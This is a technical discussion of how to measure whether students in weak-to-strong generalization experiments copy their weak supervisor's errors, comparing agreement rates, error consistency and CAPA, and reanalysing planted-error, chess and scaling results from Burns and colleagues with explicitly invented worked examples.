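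Goel and colleagues also split the test items by whether the supervisor and the student trained on the ground truth were right. Where the supervisor was wrong and that student was right, the weakly supervised student was right 71.9% of the time. On yes-or-no items, this means it repeated the supervisor's error on the other 28%. Difficulty is a weaker explanation here, since the same model could answer these items after training on correct labels. But two students trained on the ground truth with different random seeds would also disagree on some items, and the items selected because one student got them right include some it got right by luck. Training a second student on the ground truth would show how much of the 28% is ordinary variation.

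The 28% and the estimate of 52% together also limit the excess agreement. Of the items the supervisor gets wrong, the weakly supervised student can add errors only on the 48% that the ground-truth-trained student gets right, so the excess is at most about 0.28 × 0.48, or 13 to 14 percentage points. The excess would be smaller if the weakly supervised student corrected any of the other student's errors.

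The same caution applies to the opposite group, where the supervisor was right and the ground-truth-trained student was wrong. The weakly supervised student got 42.2% of these items right. Random guessing would get about half of them right, and another student trained on ground truth would probably get some right too, so Goel and colleagues overstate their case when they say that this result can only be due to knowledge passed on by the supervisor.

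Overall agreement is still useful for comparing students that share a supervisor and a test set, because the supervisor's accuracy is then the same for all of them. If the students also start from the same pretrained model, a difference in A comes from how they were trained or from chance. In the example, the weakly supervised student agrees with the supervisor on 81% of items and the ground-truth-trained student on 78.5%. If errors were independent, the weakly supervised student's lower accuracy would put its agreement 3.8 points below the other student's. Its agreement is 2.5 points higher, so training on weak labels has made its answers more like the supervisor's. It may have copied errors, or it may have learned the task less well and missed more of the hard items.

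### When the two students differ in accuracy

The weakly supervised student makes 250 errors, and the student trained on ground truth makes 155. Of the 95 additional errors, 60 are on items the supervisor gets wrong and make up the excess agreement. The other 35 are on items the supervisor gets right, where there was no error to copy, so the weak labels have made the student worse in general.

Excess agreement could arise even if the student copied nothing. A soft label of 0.55 gives the student little information about the right answer, and wrong labels make it harder to infer the task. A student that has learned less will make extra errors, mostly on harder items, and the items the supervisor gets wrong tend to be harder. Excess agreement counts these extra errors the same way as copied ones.

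In the worked example, lower accuracy alone could account for the whole excess of 0.20. The ground-truth-trained student makes 77% of its errors on supervisor-wrong items. If a student with 75% accuracy divided its 250 errors in the same proportion, 194 would be on supervisor-wrong items and W would be 65%. A second estimate keeps the odds ratio fixed instead. The ground-truth-trained student's odds of being wrong are 2 to 3 on supervisor-wrong items and 1 to 19 on supervisor-right ones, a ratio of 12.7. A student with 75% accuracy and the same ratio would have a W of about 59%. The observed 60% lies between the two estimates.

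Both extrapolations could be wrong, because a student that has learned less may fail on different items from those the arithmetic assumes. A researcher could check this directly by training a student on ground truth with fewer examples, or stopping its training earlier, so that its accuracy is also 75%. Another option is to train a student on labels with as many errors as the supervisor's, but scattered at random so that there is no pattern to learn. If these students had a W of 45%, for example, copying could explain the remaining 15 points or so of the observed 60%.

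Excess agreement can also understate copying. The supervisor and the ground-truth-trained student both train on ground-truth labels from the same dataset, so both may learn the same shortcut, such as treating every review that contains "not" as negative. If the weakly supervised student learns this shortcut from the supervisor's labels, it copies the resulting errors, but the subtraction removes them because the ground-truth-trained student makes them too. Excess agreement is therefore best read as the change in W when weak labels replace true ones, rather than as a count of copied errors.

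### A second supervisor

Another control is to train a second supervisor of the same size, with a different random seed or different training items, and never show its labels to the student. If the student has learned its own supervisor's particular errors, it should repeat them more often than the second supervisor's. If it only makes errors on items that are hard for small models in general, it should repeat both supervisors' errors equally often.

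The informative items are those that only one of the two supervisors gets wrong. Suppose both supervisors are 70% accurate on 1,000 items, so each misses 300, and that they miss 220 items in common. Each then misses 80 items that the other gets right, and these two groups of 80 should be about equally hard. If the student misses 140 of the shared 220, 40 of the 80 that only its own supervisor misses, and 24 of the 80 that only the other misses, then W is 180 out of 300, or 60%, against its own supervisor and 164 out of 300, or 55%, against the other.

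The difference of 16 items, about 5 points of W, is hard to explain by shared difficulty or a general loss of accuracy, since either would raise both values alike. But it probably underestimates copying. Small models of the same kind tend to make many of the same mistakes, and the student may have learned those from its supervisor too. Such mistakes raise agreement with both supervisors equally and cancel out of the difference, so this control detects only errors peculiar to one supervisor. The comparison with the ground-truth-trained student, which gives 20 points in the example, also includes mistakes typical of small models and any effect of lower accuracy.

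Studies that compare the errors of people and image classifiers face a similar problem. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) argue that the match between a model's errors and a person's means little without knowing how closely two people's errors match. If people don't agree with one another on a set of images, a low match between model and person doesn't show that the model works differently. They reanalysed people's answers to photographs altered by distortions such as blur or added noise, in 65 combinations of type and strength. People's patterns of error depended mainly on how hard the images were. Errors were more similar between conditions of similar difficulty than between conditions with the same type of distortion (effect sizes of about 0.60 and 0.16). So difficulty can affect which mistakes people make as well as how many.

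### Error consistency

Research on vision has also produced the most common way to correct agreement for chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to test whether two systems make errors on the same inputs. It applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between two raters, to whether each answer is right or wrong:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

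Here "observed" is the share of items where both systems are right or both are wrong. "Expected" is what that share would be if the systems kept their accuracies but made errors independently. For a supervisor and a student with accuracies p and s, it is ps + (1 − p)(1 − s). κ is 0 when the errors overlap as much as chance would predict, and 1 when the two systems are wrong on exactly the same items.

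On a yes-or-no task, observed overlap is the same as overall agreement. In the example, the calculation is:

| | Weakly supervised student | Ground-truth-trained student |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement (A) | 0.810 | 0.785 |
| Expected agreement | 0.600 | 0.638 |
| κ | 0.21/0.40 = 0.53 | 0.147/0.362 = 0.41 |

The student trained on ground truth has a κ of 0.41, even though its training used none of the supervisor's labels. The correction for chance removes only the overlap that independent errors would produce. Like the reference value 1 − s, κ therefore doesn't distinguish copying from errors that both models make because the items are hard.

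Writing κ as a covariance makes this clearer. The difference between observed and expected overlap is twice the covariance between one system being right and the other being right, so it is positive whenever the two tend to succeed on the same items. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) uses a version of κ that doesn't need a second set of individual answers. It compares 45 vision models with ten people who had identified objects from silhouettes. Instead of one person's answers, it uses the share of the ten people who recognised each image, which measures how hard that image is for people. A high κ in this study means that a model fails on images people find hard.

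Geirhos and colleagues warn that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient evidence that two systems use the same strategy, since a correlation between errors may come from a common cause. They tested sixteen neural networks, all trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, on three sets of altered images such as silhouettes and line drawings. The networks agreed with one another about which images were hard more than people did, though none had trained on another's answers. They did share the same training images and labels, much as a supervisor and a student trained on ground truth have labels from the same dataset.

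Under one interpretation, κ seems to measure copying directly. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that copies another's response with probability c and otherwise answers independently. κ equals c if the two systems are equally accurate; otherwise, it is c multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch in accuracy.

For a student and supervisor with two possible answers, c can be found from R and W. Let t be the student's accuracy when it isn't copying. On supervisor-right items, it agrees if it copies or if it answers correctly by itself, so R = c + (1 − c)t. On supervisor-wrong items it agrees if it copies or makes its own error, so W = c + (1 − c)(1 − t). Adding the two gives R + W = 1 + c, and therefore

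c = R + W − 1

The value of c is 0.50 for the weakly supervised student and 0.35 for the ground-truth-trained one. Taken literally, the second value means that the student copied 35% of its answers from a supervisor whose labels it never saw. The model treats all overlap beyond chance as copying, but students and supervisors can also make the same errors because the same items are hard for both. c therefore measures how strong the overlap is but doesn't identify its cause.

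### Comparing kappa between students

Even as a description of overlap, κ is hard to compare between students because it still depends on accuracy. If either system were perfectly accurate, κ would be 0 whatever the other did. A supervisor with 70% accuracy and a ground-truth-trained student with 84.5% must disagree on at least 14.5% of items, so their κ can't be higher than 0.60. The weakly supervised student's accuracy is closer to the supervisor's, so its κ could be as high as 0.875. The weakly supervised student has the higher κ, but it reaches 60% of its maximum, while the ground-truth-trained student reaches 68%.

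Klein and colleagues recommend choosing test items so that the reference system, here the supervisor, is right on half of them. The factor for mismatched accuracies then equals 1, and κ equals c. In the example, a researcher could use all 300 items the supervisor gets wrong and a random 300 of those it gets right. The expected κ would be R + W − 1, or 0.50 for one student and 0.35 for the other. Balancing the items removes the limit that mismatched accuracies put on κ, but a student that has learned less can still overlap more with the supervisor on hard items.

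Estimates of κ are also noisy. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of classifiers with a true κ of 0.5 and found that a 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items, wider than the gap between 0.53 and 0.41 in the example. They also put confidence intervals on published comparisons of vision models. The general difference between people and machines held up, but many of the differences between models were not statistically significant. To get an interval, they resample the test items with replacement, recalculate κ each time and take the middle 95% of the results. For two students of the same supervisor, resampling the same items for both gives an interval for the difference between their κ values directly.

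### CAPA and tasks with more than two answers

Error consistency is based only on whether each answer is right or wrong. When a task has more than two possible answers, it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. It also ignores the models' confidence. Goel and colleagues proposed chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA) to deal with both problems. CAPA has the same form as κ but defines observed and expected agreement differently.

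For each item, observed agreement is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. This means multiplying the probabilities that the models give to each option, adding up the products, and averaging over all items. Expected agreement is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)m

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models put on the correct option, and m is the average of 1/(K − 1) over the items. The first term is chance agreement on the correct option. The second is chance agreement on a wrong one, if each model spreads its remaining probability evenly.

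Using probabilities softens the 50% threshold that makes borderline items so influential in W. Observed agreement is 0.4998 for predictions of 0.49 and 0.51, and 0.5098 for 0.51 and 0.99. These values are nearly the same, although under W the first pair disagrees and the second agrees. Using probabilities also means that two models with identical predictions don't have full agreement unless they are certain. If both put 0.8 on the same option of a yes-or-no item, the observed agreement is 0.68.

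When there are two options and each model puts all its probability on one of them, CAPA equals error consistency, so the students in the yes-or-no example again score 0.53 and 0.41. The two measures differ for chess. In the earlier example of 5,000 puzzles, the supervisor solves 40% and the student 50%. Both are right on 1,600 and both are wrong on 2,100, but they choose the same wrong move on only 600 of those. Error consistency is 0.48, because it counts all 2,100 shared failures as agreement. If every position has 30 legal moves, CAPA is 0.29.

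CAPA is closer to what W measures in chess, but it also assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly across the wrong options. Most legal moves in a chess position are obviously bad, so two players who both go wrong will often choose the same plausible wrong move. When items have a tempting wrong option, two models can have a positive CAPA even if neither learned from the other and all items are equally hard.

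### Similarity before weak-to-strong training

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to predict how much a student would gain from training on weak labels. They measured the similarity between the supervisor and the student's base model on a validation set, then trained the student on the weak labels and measured its gain in accuracy on the test set. Across all runs, students less similar to their supervisor tended to gain more, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain.

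Much of this relationship reflects accuracy, because a student that starts far behind its supervisor tends to be less similar to it and also has more to learn. After controlling for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, which was statistically significant but corresponds to only about 12% of the remaining variation. Goel and colleagues interpret this as evidence that students gain from knowledge that they lack and the supervisor has. They say they haven't established causation, because nobody has a reliable way to make a model less similar to another without harming its abilities.

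The similarity predates training, so none of it can be due to copying in that experiment, and the correlation doesn't measure how many errors the students copied afterwards. It does suggest another reference value, the W of the student before any finetuning, which would show how far the supervisor's errors overlapped with mistakes the model already made. This value would be a poor substitute for that of the ground-truth-trained student, though. The base students averaged 75.1% accuracy and the ground-truth-trained ones 86.3%, so training on the task removes many errors that have nothing to do with the weak labels.

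Goel and colleagues also used CAPA to study language models as judges. Nine models judged whether other models' free-text answers to 8,707 exam-style questions were correct, without seeing the official answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A language model used to check the ground truth might likewise accept some of the supervisor's errors as correct if it resembles the supervisor, which would remove those items from the supervisor-wrong group.

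Similarity between models also appears to grow with their ability. Goel and colleagues collected the answers of 130 language models to two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, and sorted the models into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model with others in its group, leaving out pairs from the same developer so that shared training or distillation (training one model on another's outputs) would not distort the result. The more accurate models had more similar errors, even with CAPA's correction for accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues don't think question difficulty explains the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and using a different architecture, Mamba, did not seem enough to avoid it.

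These comparisons were between models of similar accuracy, whereas weak-to-strong experiments pair a weak model with a strong one, so the trend may not carry over. Still, it shows that the overlap to expect without copying can depend on which models are compared. Each student therefore needs its own reference value of W, since a value from a ground-truth-trained student of one size is not a safe reference for a student of another size.

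## Testing the measure with errors planted on purpose

With a real supervisor, nobody knows how many of the shared errors the student copied, so there is nothing to check W against. If researchers plant the errors in the labels, they know which labels are wrong and whether the errors follow a pattern that a student could learn. Burns and colleagues ran several such experiments. They plotted accuracy, PGR and overall agreement, but not W, so W has to be inferred from the two-answer formulas. The numbers in the worked examples below are invented.

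### Linear probes with known errors

The first three experiments use yes-or-no items from SciQ, a dataset of science questions. The team ran the items through a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal features. The supervisor and student were both linear probes, which are simple classifiers that weight these features while the model stays fixed. The supervisor received only the first k features. The student received all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by giving the extra features a weight of zero. The supervisor trained on 10,000 items, then gave hard labels to another 13,000 for the student.

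A perfect copy of the supervisor would have W = 1 and R = 1. The actual students came close to this. They were not much more accurate than their supervisors, and agreement was well above the supervisor's accuracy, though below 100%. Burns and colleagues put the remaining disagreement down to limited data and light regularization. If s equals p, corrections and new errors cancel out, so half of all disagreements are on items the supervisor gets wrong:

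W = 1 − (1 − A) / (2(1 − p))

For a supervisor with 70% accuracy and agreement of 95%, W is 92%. Shared difficulty can't explain all of that agreement if a probe trained on the ground truth does much better. A probe with 85% accuracy, for example, makes 150 errors per 1,000 items. Even if they all fell on the 300 items the supervisor gets wrong, the probe's W would be 50%, so excess agreement would be at least 42 points.

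In the second experiment, the team randomly flipped ground-truth labels until they were as accurate as the earlier supervisors' labels. Students trained on the flipped set became substantially more accurate than its labels. This is possible because random flips leave most labels correct. If 30% of labels are flipped, items that clearly deserve a "yes" are still labeled "yes" 70% of the time, so a student that fits the average gives the right answer.

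To calculate W here, a researcher has to flip the test labels at the same rate as the training labels. The student matches a flipped label only when it gets the item wrong itself. Since the flips fall equally on easy and hard items, W = 1 − s, where s is the student's accuracy. This is the value for independent errors. A student with 85% accuracy, trained on labels with 70% accuracy, would have a W of 15%. It would agree with the labels on 64% of all items, which is below the labels' 70% accuracy.

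If a student trained on the ground truth reached 90% accuracy, its W would be 10%, so excess agreement would be 5 points even though it had no errors to copy.

The third experiment mixed the two kinds of error. The team took labels from a supervisor with 300 features and flipped various shares of them at random. The student's accuracy ended up close to what the supervisor's had been before the flips. Suppose that the supervisor is 80% accurate, that 10% of its labels are flipped, and that the student gives exactly the supervisor's original answers. On 1,000 items:

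| | Items | Label after flipping | Student repeats the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right, label kept | 720 | right | yes |
| Supervisor right, label flipped | 80 | wrong | no |
| Supervisor wrong, label kept | 180 | wrong | yes |
| Supervisor wrong, label flipped | 20 | right | no |

The student repeats 180 of the 260 wrong labels, so W is 69%. This average doesn't show that the student repeats all the supervisor's remaining errors and none of the random ones. The student's PGR is also respectable. The labels are 74% accurate and the student is 80% accurate, so if the ceiling is 90%, it has recovered 37.5% of the gap while copying every error it could have learned. A real supervisor's errors may also be partly systematic and partly noise, in which case a middling W could mean that the student copied all the systematic errors.

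Burns and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the weak labels to improve their main results. Students then matched the weak labels less well, especially early in training, but their final performance did not improve. The mixture experiment suggests that this is because added noise doesn't remove the pattern in the original errors.

### Six sets of labels with the same accuracy

For the next experiment, the team made six sets of weak labels for each dataset. One came from the real weak supervisor. For the others, they started from the ground truth and flipped just enough labels to match that supervisor's error rate. The sets differ only in which labels are wrong, but this changes the W to expect from a student that never saw them:

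| Items with wrong labels | Expected W of a student trained on the ground truth |
|---|---|
| Those the weak supervisor gets wrong | Depends on how far the two models find the same items hard |
| Random items | Its overall error rate |
| The longest prompts | Its error rate on long prompts |
| The shortest prompts | Its error rate on short prompts |
| Those the ground-truth-trained student is least sure of | High, since many of its errors are probably here |
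| Those it is most confidently right about | Close to zero |

PGR varied widely between the sets, although all the labels were equally accurate. Students generalized well when the errors were random. The errors in the longest-prompt labels were easy to imitate, because a student only had to notice that a prompt was long and reverse its answer, and students overfitted to these labels much faster during training. Across these experiments, Burns and colleagues found that naive finetuning worked better when the errors were harder to imitate, and that the confidence loss could help even when they were easy to imitate.

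The same W can mean very different things in the last two rows of the table. Suppose the labels are 70% accurate and the student trained on ground truth makes 100 errors on 1,000 items, 80 of them among the 300 items it is least sure of. If the wrong labels are on those 300 items, this student's W is already 27%, so a weakly supervised student with the same W may have copied nothing. If the wrong labels are instead on the 300 items that the ground-truth-trained student gets right with the most confidence, a W of 27% means that training on weak labels caused 80 errors on items the model could easily have got right.

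That set is the cleanest test of copying, because W and excess agreement are almost the same. It is also the least realistic, because a weak supervisor will rarely be wrong about exactly the items that a strong model finds most obvious. Burns and colleagues make a similar point about random noise. They note that it is trivial to choose errors from which students generalize well, but that the structure of human errors is what matters for supervising future models.

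### Writing the weak label into the prompt

A small model's errors may be hard for a larger one to predict. Burns and colleagues tested what happens when they are trivial to predict. They ended every prompt with a sentence that gave the supervisor's label, "correct" or "incorrect", and asked the student what it thought. The student could match the label by repeating it.

| | Average PGR, original tasks | Average PGR, weak label in the prompt |
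|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

With naive finetuning, weak-to-strong generalization almost disappeared. The confidence loss, which rewards a student for giving confident answers of its own, still helped on several tasks, but its average was far below the original 0.8.

A PGR of zero doesn't determine W, because the student's corrections and new errors can cancel out. For example, if the supervisor is 70% accurate and the student changes 5% of the supervisor's right answers, a PGR of zero implies a W of 88%. W was probably close to 100% with naive finetuning, because the verdict was so easy to repeat, but we would need agreement figures to confirm it.

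The student also didn't have to learn when the supervisor goes wrong, because the verdict appeared in the test prompts as well. So this run tests how readily the student defers to an answer it can see, whereas in the probe experiments the student had to work out the supervisor's answer from the item.

The distinction may not matter much for the future models that Burns and colleagues worry about, which could predict a human's verdict almost as easily as if it were in the prompt. They conjecture that, of two strong models equally good at a task, the one better at imitating the labels will generalize worse under naive finetuning. They propose having third-grade children supervise today's strongest models to check how far results with small models carry over to human supervision.

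### Which part of an error a linear student inherits

The planted errors suggest that a student copies what it can represent. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this exact for a simple student that predicts by weighting a fixed set of features, as a linear probe does, and that minimizes the average squared difference between its predictions and the labels.

The supervisor's error then splits into two parts. One part is a weighted sum of the student's features, so the student can represent it. The other is uncorrelated with every such sum. With unlimited data, the student learns all of the first part and none of the second. Measured as average squares, this gives

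supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + floor

The floor is the error that would remain if the student trained on the ground truth. The student beats its supervisor only if the filtered part is larger than the floor.

Li and Cai illustrate this with a supervisor whose error of 5 consists of a component of 4 and a component of 1, and a student whose floor is 2. If the student can represent only the smaller component, its error is 1 + 2 = 3. If it can represent only the larger one, its error is 4 + 2 = 6, more than the supervisor's. In both cases the supervisor's error is the same size, and a student trained on the ground truth would have a lower error than the supervisor.

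When the floor is zero, the student's gain equals the filtered part, which is also its misfit with the supervisor. This is a special case of the misfit inequality quoted earlier, which goes back to Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They proved that its ε is zero if the student picks the best fit to the weak labels from a convex set of functions that includes the true one. (In a convex set, a weighted average of any two members is also a member.)

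The theory fits the probe experiments, although those used logistic regression instead of squared loss. A supervisor built on the first k features is a weighted sum of the student's features, so the best fit to its predictions is the supervisor itself. The student therefore loses the benefit of its extra features. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), another analysis of linear regression, also describes how a supervisor that lacks part of the relevant information limits the student, which, to match the labels, discards things it could have learned.

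Random flips behave differently because they aren't correlated with any feature. A least-squares model with d features, trained on n labels, fits about d/n of the variance of random noise in those labels. With 1,300 features and 13,000 labels, for example, this fraction is a tenth, and it shrinks as the number of labels grows.

Li and Cai also simulated groups of supervisors to see whether the most accurate ones were the most useful to a student. The correlation between accuracy and usefulness was 0.70 when errors had no preferred direction and 0.34 when they were structured. Li and Cai do not establish how often this happens in practice. The six label sets show that it can happen with language models, at least when researchers choose the errors.

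### From linear students to finetuned language models

Inherited squared error can change a lot without changing W. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" and an inherited error lowers the student's probability for it from 0.9 to 0.6. The squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.16, but the answer is still right, so W doesn't change. A shift from 0.51 to 0.49 hardly affects the squared error but makes the answer a copied mistake. The theory can therefore indicate which errors will influence a student, but not how many answers will change.

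Language model training usually uses cross-entropy rather than squared loss. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the misfit result to cross-entropy for convex sets of students. They note that the set may not be convex in most practical cases. For nonconvex sets, they give a weaker result for weighted averages of several strong models, with an extra error term that vanishes as the number of models grows.

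A bigger obstacle is that finetuning changes the features. Li and Cai show that their results hold approximately if the network stays close to a linear approximation around its starting weights, but they don't prove that it does. Burns and colleagues have evidence that finetuning on partly wrong labels makes the right answers easier to read from the features. On a subset of their NLP datasets, linear probes trained on the ground truth averaged 72% accuracy with the base model's final-layer features and 78% after they finetuned the model on weak labels. A model finetuned on the ground truth throughout reached 82%. The errors that a student can represent may shift too, so a split based on the original features could be out of date by the end of training.

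Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, are more optimistic. They argue that finetuning a large language model is mostly like fitting a linear model on features derived from the language model's gradients. In their theory, a student doesn't repeat an error on new items if the error lies outside the main directions of its representation, even if it fitted that error perfectly in training. They measure how much the student's main directions cover that the supervisor's don't. This measure needs no labels for the task, and it correlated strongly with the student's performance in experiments with 52 language models on five NLP tasks. That correlation is the best evidence that the linear account is relevant to real language models, but it concerns performance over whole test sets, so it doesn't establish which of the supervisor's errors a student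 will repeat.

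## Larger students agree less with the supervisor's errors

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less often with their supervisor on the NLP tasks, and that the trend was strongest on the items the supervisor gets wrong. One might have expected W to rise with student size, because a larger student has more capacity to learn its supervisor's mistakes. They found a similar pattern in reward modelling. For chess, the paper plots only overall agreement, which also fell as the student grew. It presents all these results as graphs, without a table of values.

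"Inverse scaling" means that larger models do worse at something than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues use the term because the students were trained to match the supervisor's weak labels, but larger students agreed with the supervisor less on test items. This surprised them because the larger students had more capacity to imitate and, according to the main text, didn't stop training early (though an appendix describes early stopping for the NLP runs). The scaling is inverse only if the score is agreement with the supervisor. On a yes-or-no task, a student that repeats fewer of the supervisor's errors gets more of those items right, so scoring by accuracy shows ordinary scaling, with larger students doing better.

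The trend persisted when the team measured cross-entropy instead of counting matching answers, so it probably doesn't come only from predictions that move slightly across the 50% threshold. Suppose the supervisor puts 0.6 on the wrong answer. If one student puts 0.55 on that answer and a larger one puts 0.45, only the smaller student counts as agreeing, but their cross-entropies against the supervisor's label are close, at 0.68 and 0.72. If the larger student instead puts 0.10 on it, its cross-entropy is 1.42. Cross-entropy has the same weakness as W, though, because it also rises when a student becomes more confident in the right answer for reasons unrelated to the supervisor.

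The caption of the agreement graphs describes the trend as a decrease with "larger student-supervisor gaps". A gap can also widen because the supervisor is smaller, so isolating the effect of student size on W requires comparing students of the same supervisor.

### Does a lower W mean less copying?

It is tempting to conclude that larger students imitate their supervisors less. Written out, the argument is:

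1. Students of different sizes learned from the same supervisor and answered the same test items.
2. The larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors.
3. A student that repeats fewer errors has copied fewer errors.
4. Larger students therefore copy less.

The first two steps hold for the NLP tasks, but step 3 doesn't follow. On yes-or-no items, W is the student's error rate on the items the supervisor gets wrong, and larger models usually make fewer errors on those items even if they never see a weak label. A student with accuracy s gets a share 1 − s of all items wrong, so its W can't be higher than (1 − s)/(1 − p), where p is the supervisor's accuracy. If p is 70%, this limit is 83% for a student with 75% accuracy and 27% for one with 92%. The limit also applies to students trained on ground truth, so their W must approach zero as their accuracy approaches 100%.

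The following invented numbers show what can happen when each student has its own reference. The test has 1,000 yes-or-no items, and the supervisor gets 300 of them wrong.

| | Small student, weak labels | Small student, ground truth | Large student, weak labels | Large student, ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| R | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Accuracy | 71.9% | 75.0% | 79.3% | 91.9% |
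| Overall agreement | 86.9% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 73.9% |

The large weakly supervised student's W is 20 points lower than the small one's, and its overall agreement is almost 5 points lower. Its accuracy is higher, and its PGR is 0.42, compared with 0.38 for the small student. Burns and colleagues reported differences in the same directions on their NLP tasks. But excess agreement, the difference in W between the weakly supervised student and the ground-truth-trained one, is 0.15 for the small student and 0.35 for the large one. The weak labels add 45 errors on supervisor-wrong items for the small student and 105 for the large one.

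We can't tell from this which student copies more, because the large student's excess agreement also has more room to grow. When trained on the ground truth, the small student gets 40% of the supervisor-wrong items right, so weak labels can add errors on at most 40% of them. The large student's limit is 80%. The excess is 38% of the limit for the small student and 44% for the large one. Excess and share of the limit can also rank the students differently. If the large student's W were 0.45, its excess would be 0.25, which is above the small student's 0.15 but only 31% of its limit, compared with the small student's 38%.

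The share is more useful for finding out how often weak labels turn a right answer into the supervisor's wrong one. It equals that rate if the weakly supervised student corrects none of the other student's errors. Goel and colleagues measured the rate directly and found 28%, but their students were too close in size to show whether it changes with size. Repeating the measurement on students that differ in size by a factor of 100 or more would test step 4 much better than raw W does.

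*Explanation, Debate, Align* also reports agreement by student size, but it is hard to count as a replication. It describes replacing the output layer of GPT-4-family models accessed through an API, but an ordinary API doesn't give users access to that layer.

### What the published accuracies imply

Accuracies give some indication of how the loss from weak labels changes with size. Let s* and R* be the accuracy and R of the ground-truth-trained student. Subtracting the two students' accuracies gives

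s* − s = (1 − p) × excess agreement + p(R* − R)

The left side is the accuracy the student loses by training on weak labels. In the example, the small student loses 31 correct answers, because it makes 45 more errors on items the supervisor gets wrong and 14 fewer on items the supervisor gets right. The large student loses 126, with 105 more errors on the first group and 21 more on the second.

Burns and colleagues report a median PGR of about 25% for naive finetuning on NLP tasks with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, so about three quarters of a very wide gap remained. A student the same size as its supervisor has almost no gap to close, so it can lose little accuracy to weak labels. The total loss from weak labels must have grown somewhere between these sizes, even though W fell.

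The equation doesn't determine on which items the extra losses occurred. If most were on items the supervisor gets wrong, excess agreement rose with student size. If most were on items the supervisor gets right, the labels made the student worse without making it repeat more errors. The test answers of the ground-truth-trained student at each size would show which happened.

### Less agreement without better results

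In chess, agreement fell without a matching improvement in performance. For a given supervisor, larger students agreed with it less but also had a lower PGR. With the smallest supervisors, students' accuracy stayed roughly flat as they grew.

This is possible because a chess student can replace the supervisor's wrong move with a different wrong move. Suppose a supervisor solves 1,000 of 5,000 puzzles, and two students each solve 1,400:

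| | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Solves puzzles the supervisor solved | 800 | 750 |
| Solves puzzles the supervisor missed | 600 | 650 |
| Repeats the supervisor's wrong move | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| Plays a different wrong move where the supervisor missed | 1,800 | 2,350 |
| W | 40% | 25% |
| Overall agreement | 48% | 35% |
| Accuracy | 28% | 28% |

If training on ground truth would bring the smaller student to 40% accuracy and the larger one to 60%, their performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.40 and 0.20, respectively. The larger student repeats 600 fewer of the supervisor's errors, but it solves no more puzzles than the smaller one and recovers a smaller share of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and its own ground-truth accuracy.

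Some of the real students did worse than this. Burns and colleagues found that strong students trained by much weaker supervisors sometimes solved fewer puzzles than the same model without finetuning. The base models had seen chess games in pretraining, all between players rated at least 1800, so they could already play to some extent. Perhaps finetuning taught the students to play like weak players in general, but not which mistake the supervisor would make in each position. W would not capture most of this imitation, because it only counts exact matches. Testing this explanation would require the students' individual moves.

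Large chess students could learn more from weak supervision than the flat accuracy suggested. The team also tried bootstrapping, in which the supervisor trains a slightly larger model, that model labels new puzzles for a larger one, and so on. With two intermediate models and a new set of 50,000 puzzles at each step, accuracy kept rising with student size. Bootstrapping brought only small improvements on NLP tasks and none in reward modelling, where PGR did not fall in the same way as the gap widened. The last student never trains directly on the original supervisor's labels, so comparing the two would show how many of the supervisor's errors survived the chain.

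In reward modelling, larger students also agreed less with the supervisor's errors, so they matched the human preference more often on those items. PGR still stayed low.

### Errors that are hard to fit

Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when finetuning data is limited. They cite two earlier papers on distillation, *Born Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello et al., 2018) and *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton et al., 2021). By their account, both papers reported that models have surprising difficulty matching another model's predictions, even when they have enough capacity to do so.

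This can explain why agreement stays below 100%, but not why it falls with size. If capacity were the only obstacle, a larger student should learn the supervisor's errors more easily. Those errors must therefore be harder for larger models to learn from the same labels, or less likely to affect their answers.

Prior knowledge of the task could make larger students agree less with the supervisor's errors, even if the weak labels affect them just as strongly. Larger pretrained models are more likely to know the right answer before finetuning begins. For example, a small student might give the right answer a probability of 0.55, while a large one gives it 0.95. Suppose that training on the weak labels divides the odds of the right answer by three for both students. The small student's probability falls to 0.29, so it now repeats the supervisor's error and adds to W. The large student's falls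 to 0.86, so it is still right.

Burns and colleagues found some evidence that larger models start with more usable knowledge. On seven of the NLP tasks, they prompted models of different sizes with either no examples or five correctly labelled ones. Most sizes did poorly, but the larger models were much more accurate. With five examples, the largest models were competitive on many tasks with models finetuned on the ground truth. When the weak supervisor labelled the examples instead, the largest students did about as well as naive finetuning, or better. Pretraining may have helped them, since the data probably included science questions similar to those in SciQ. W might fall less with size on tasks absent from every model's pretraining data.

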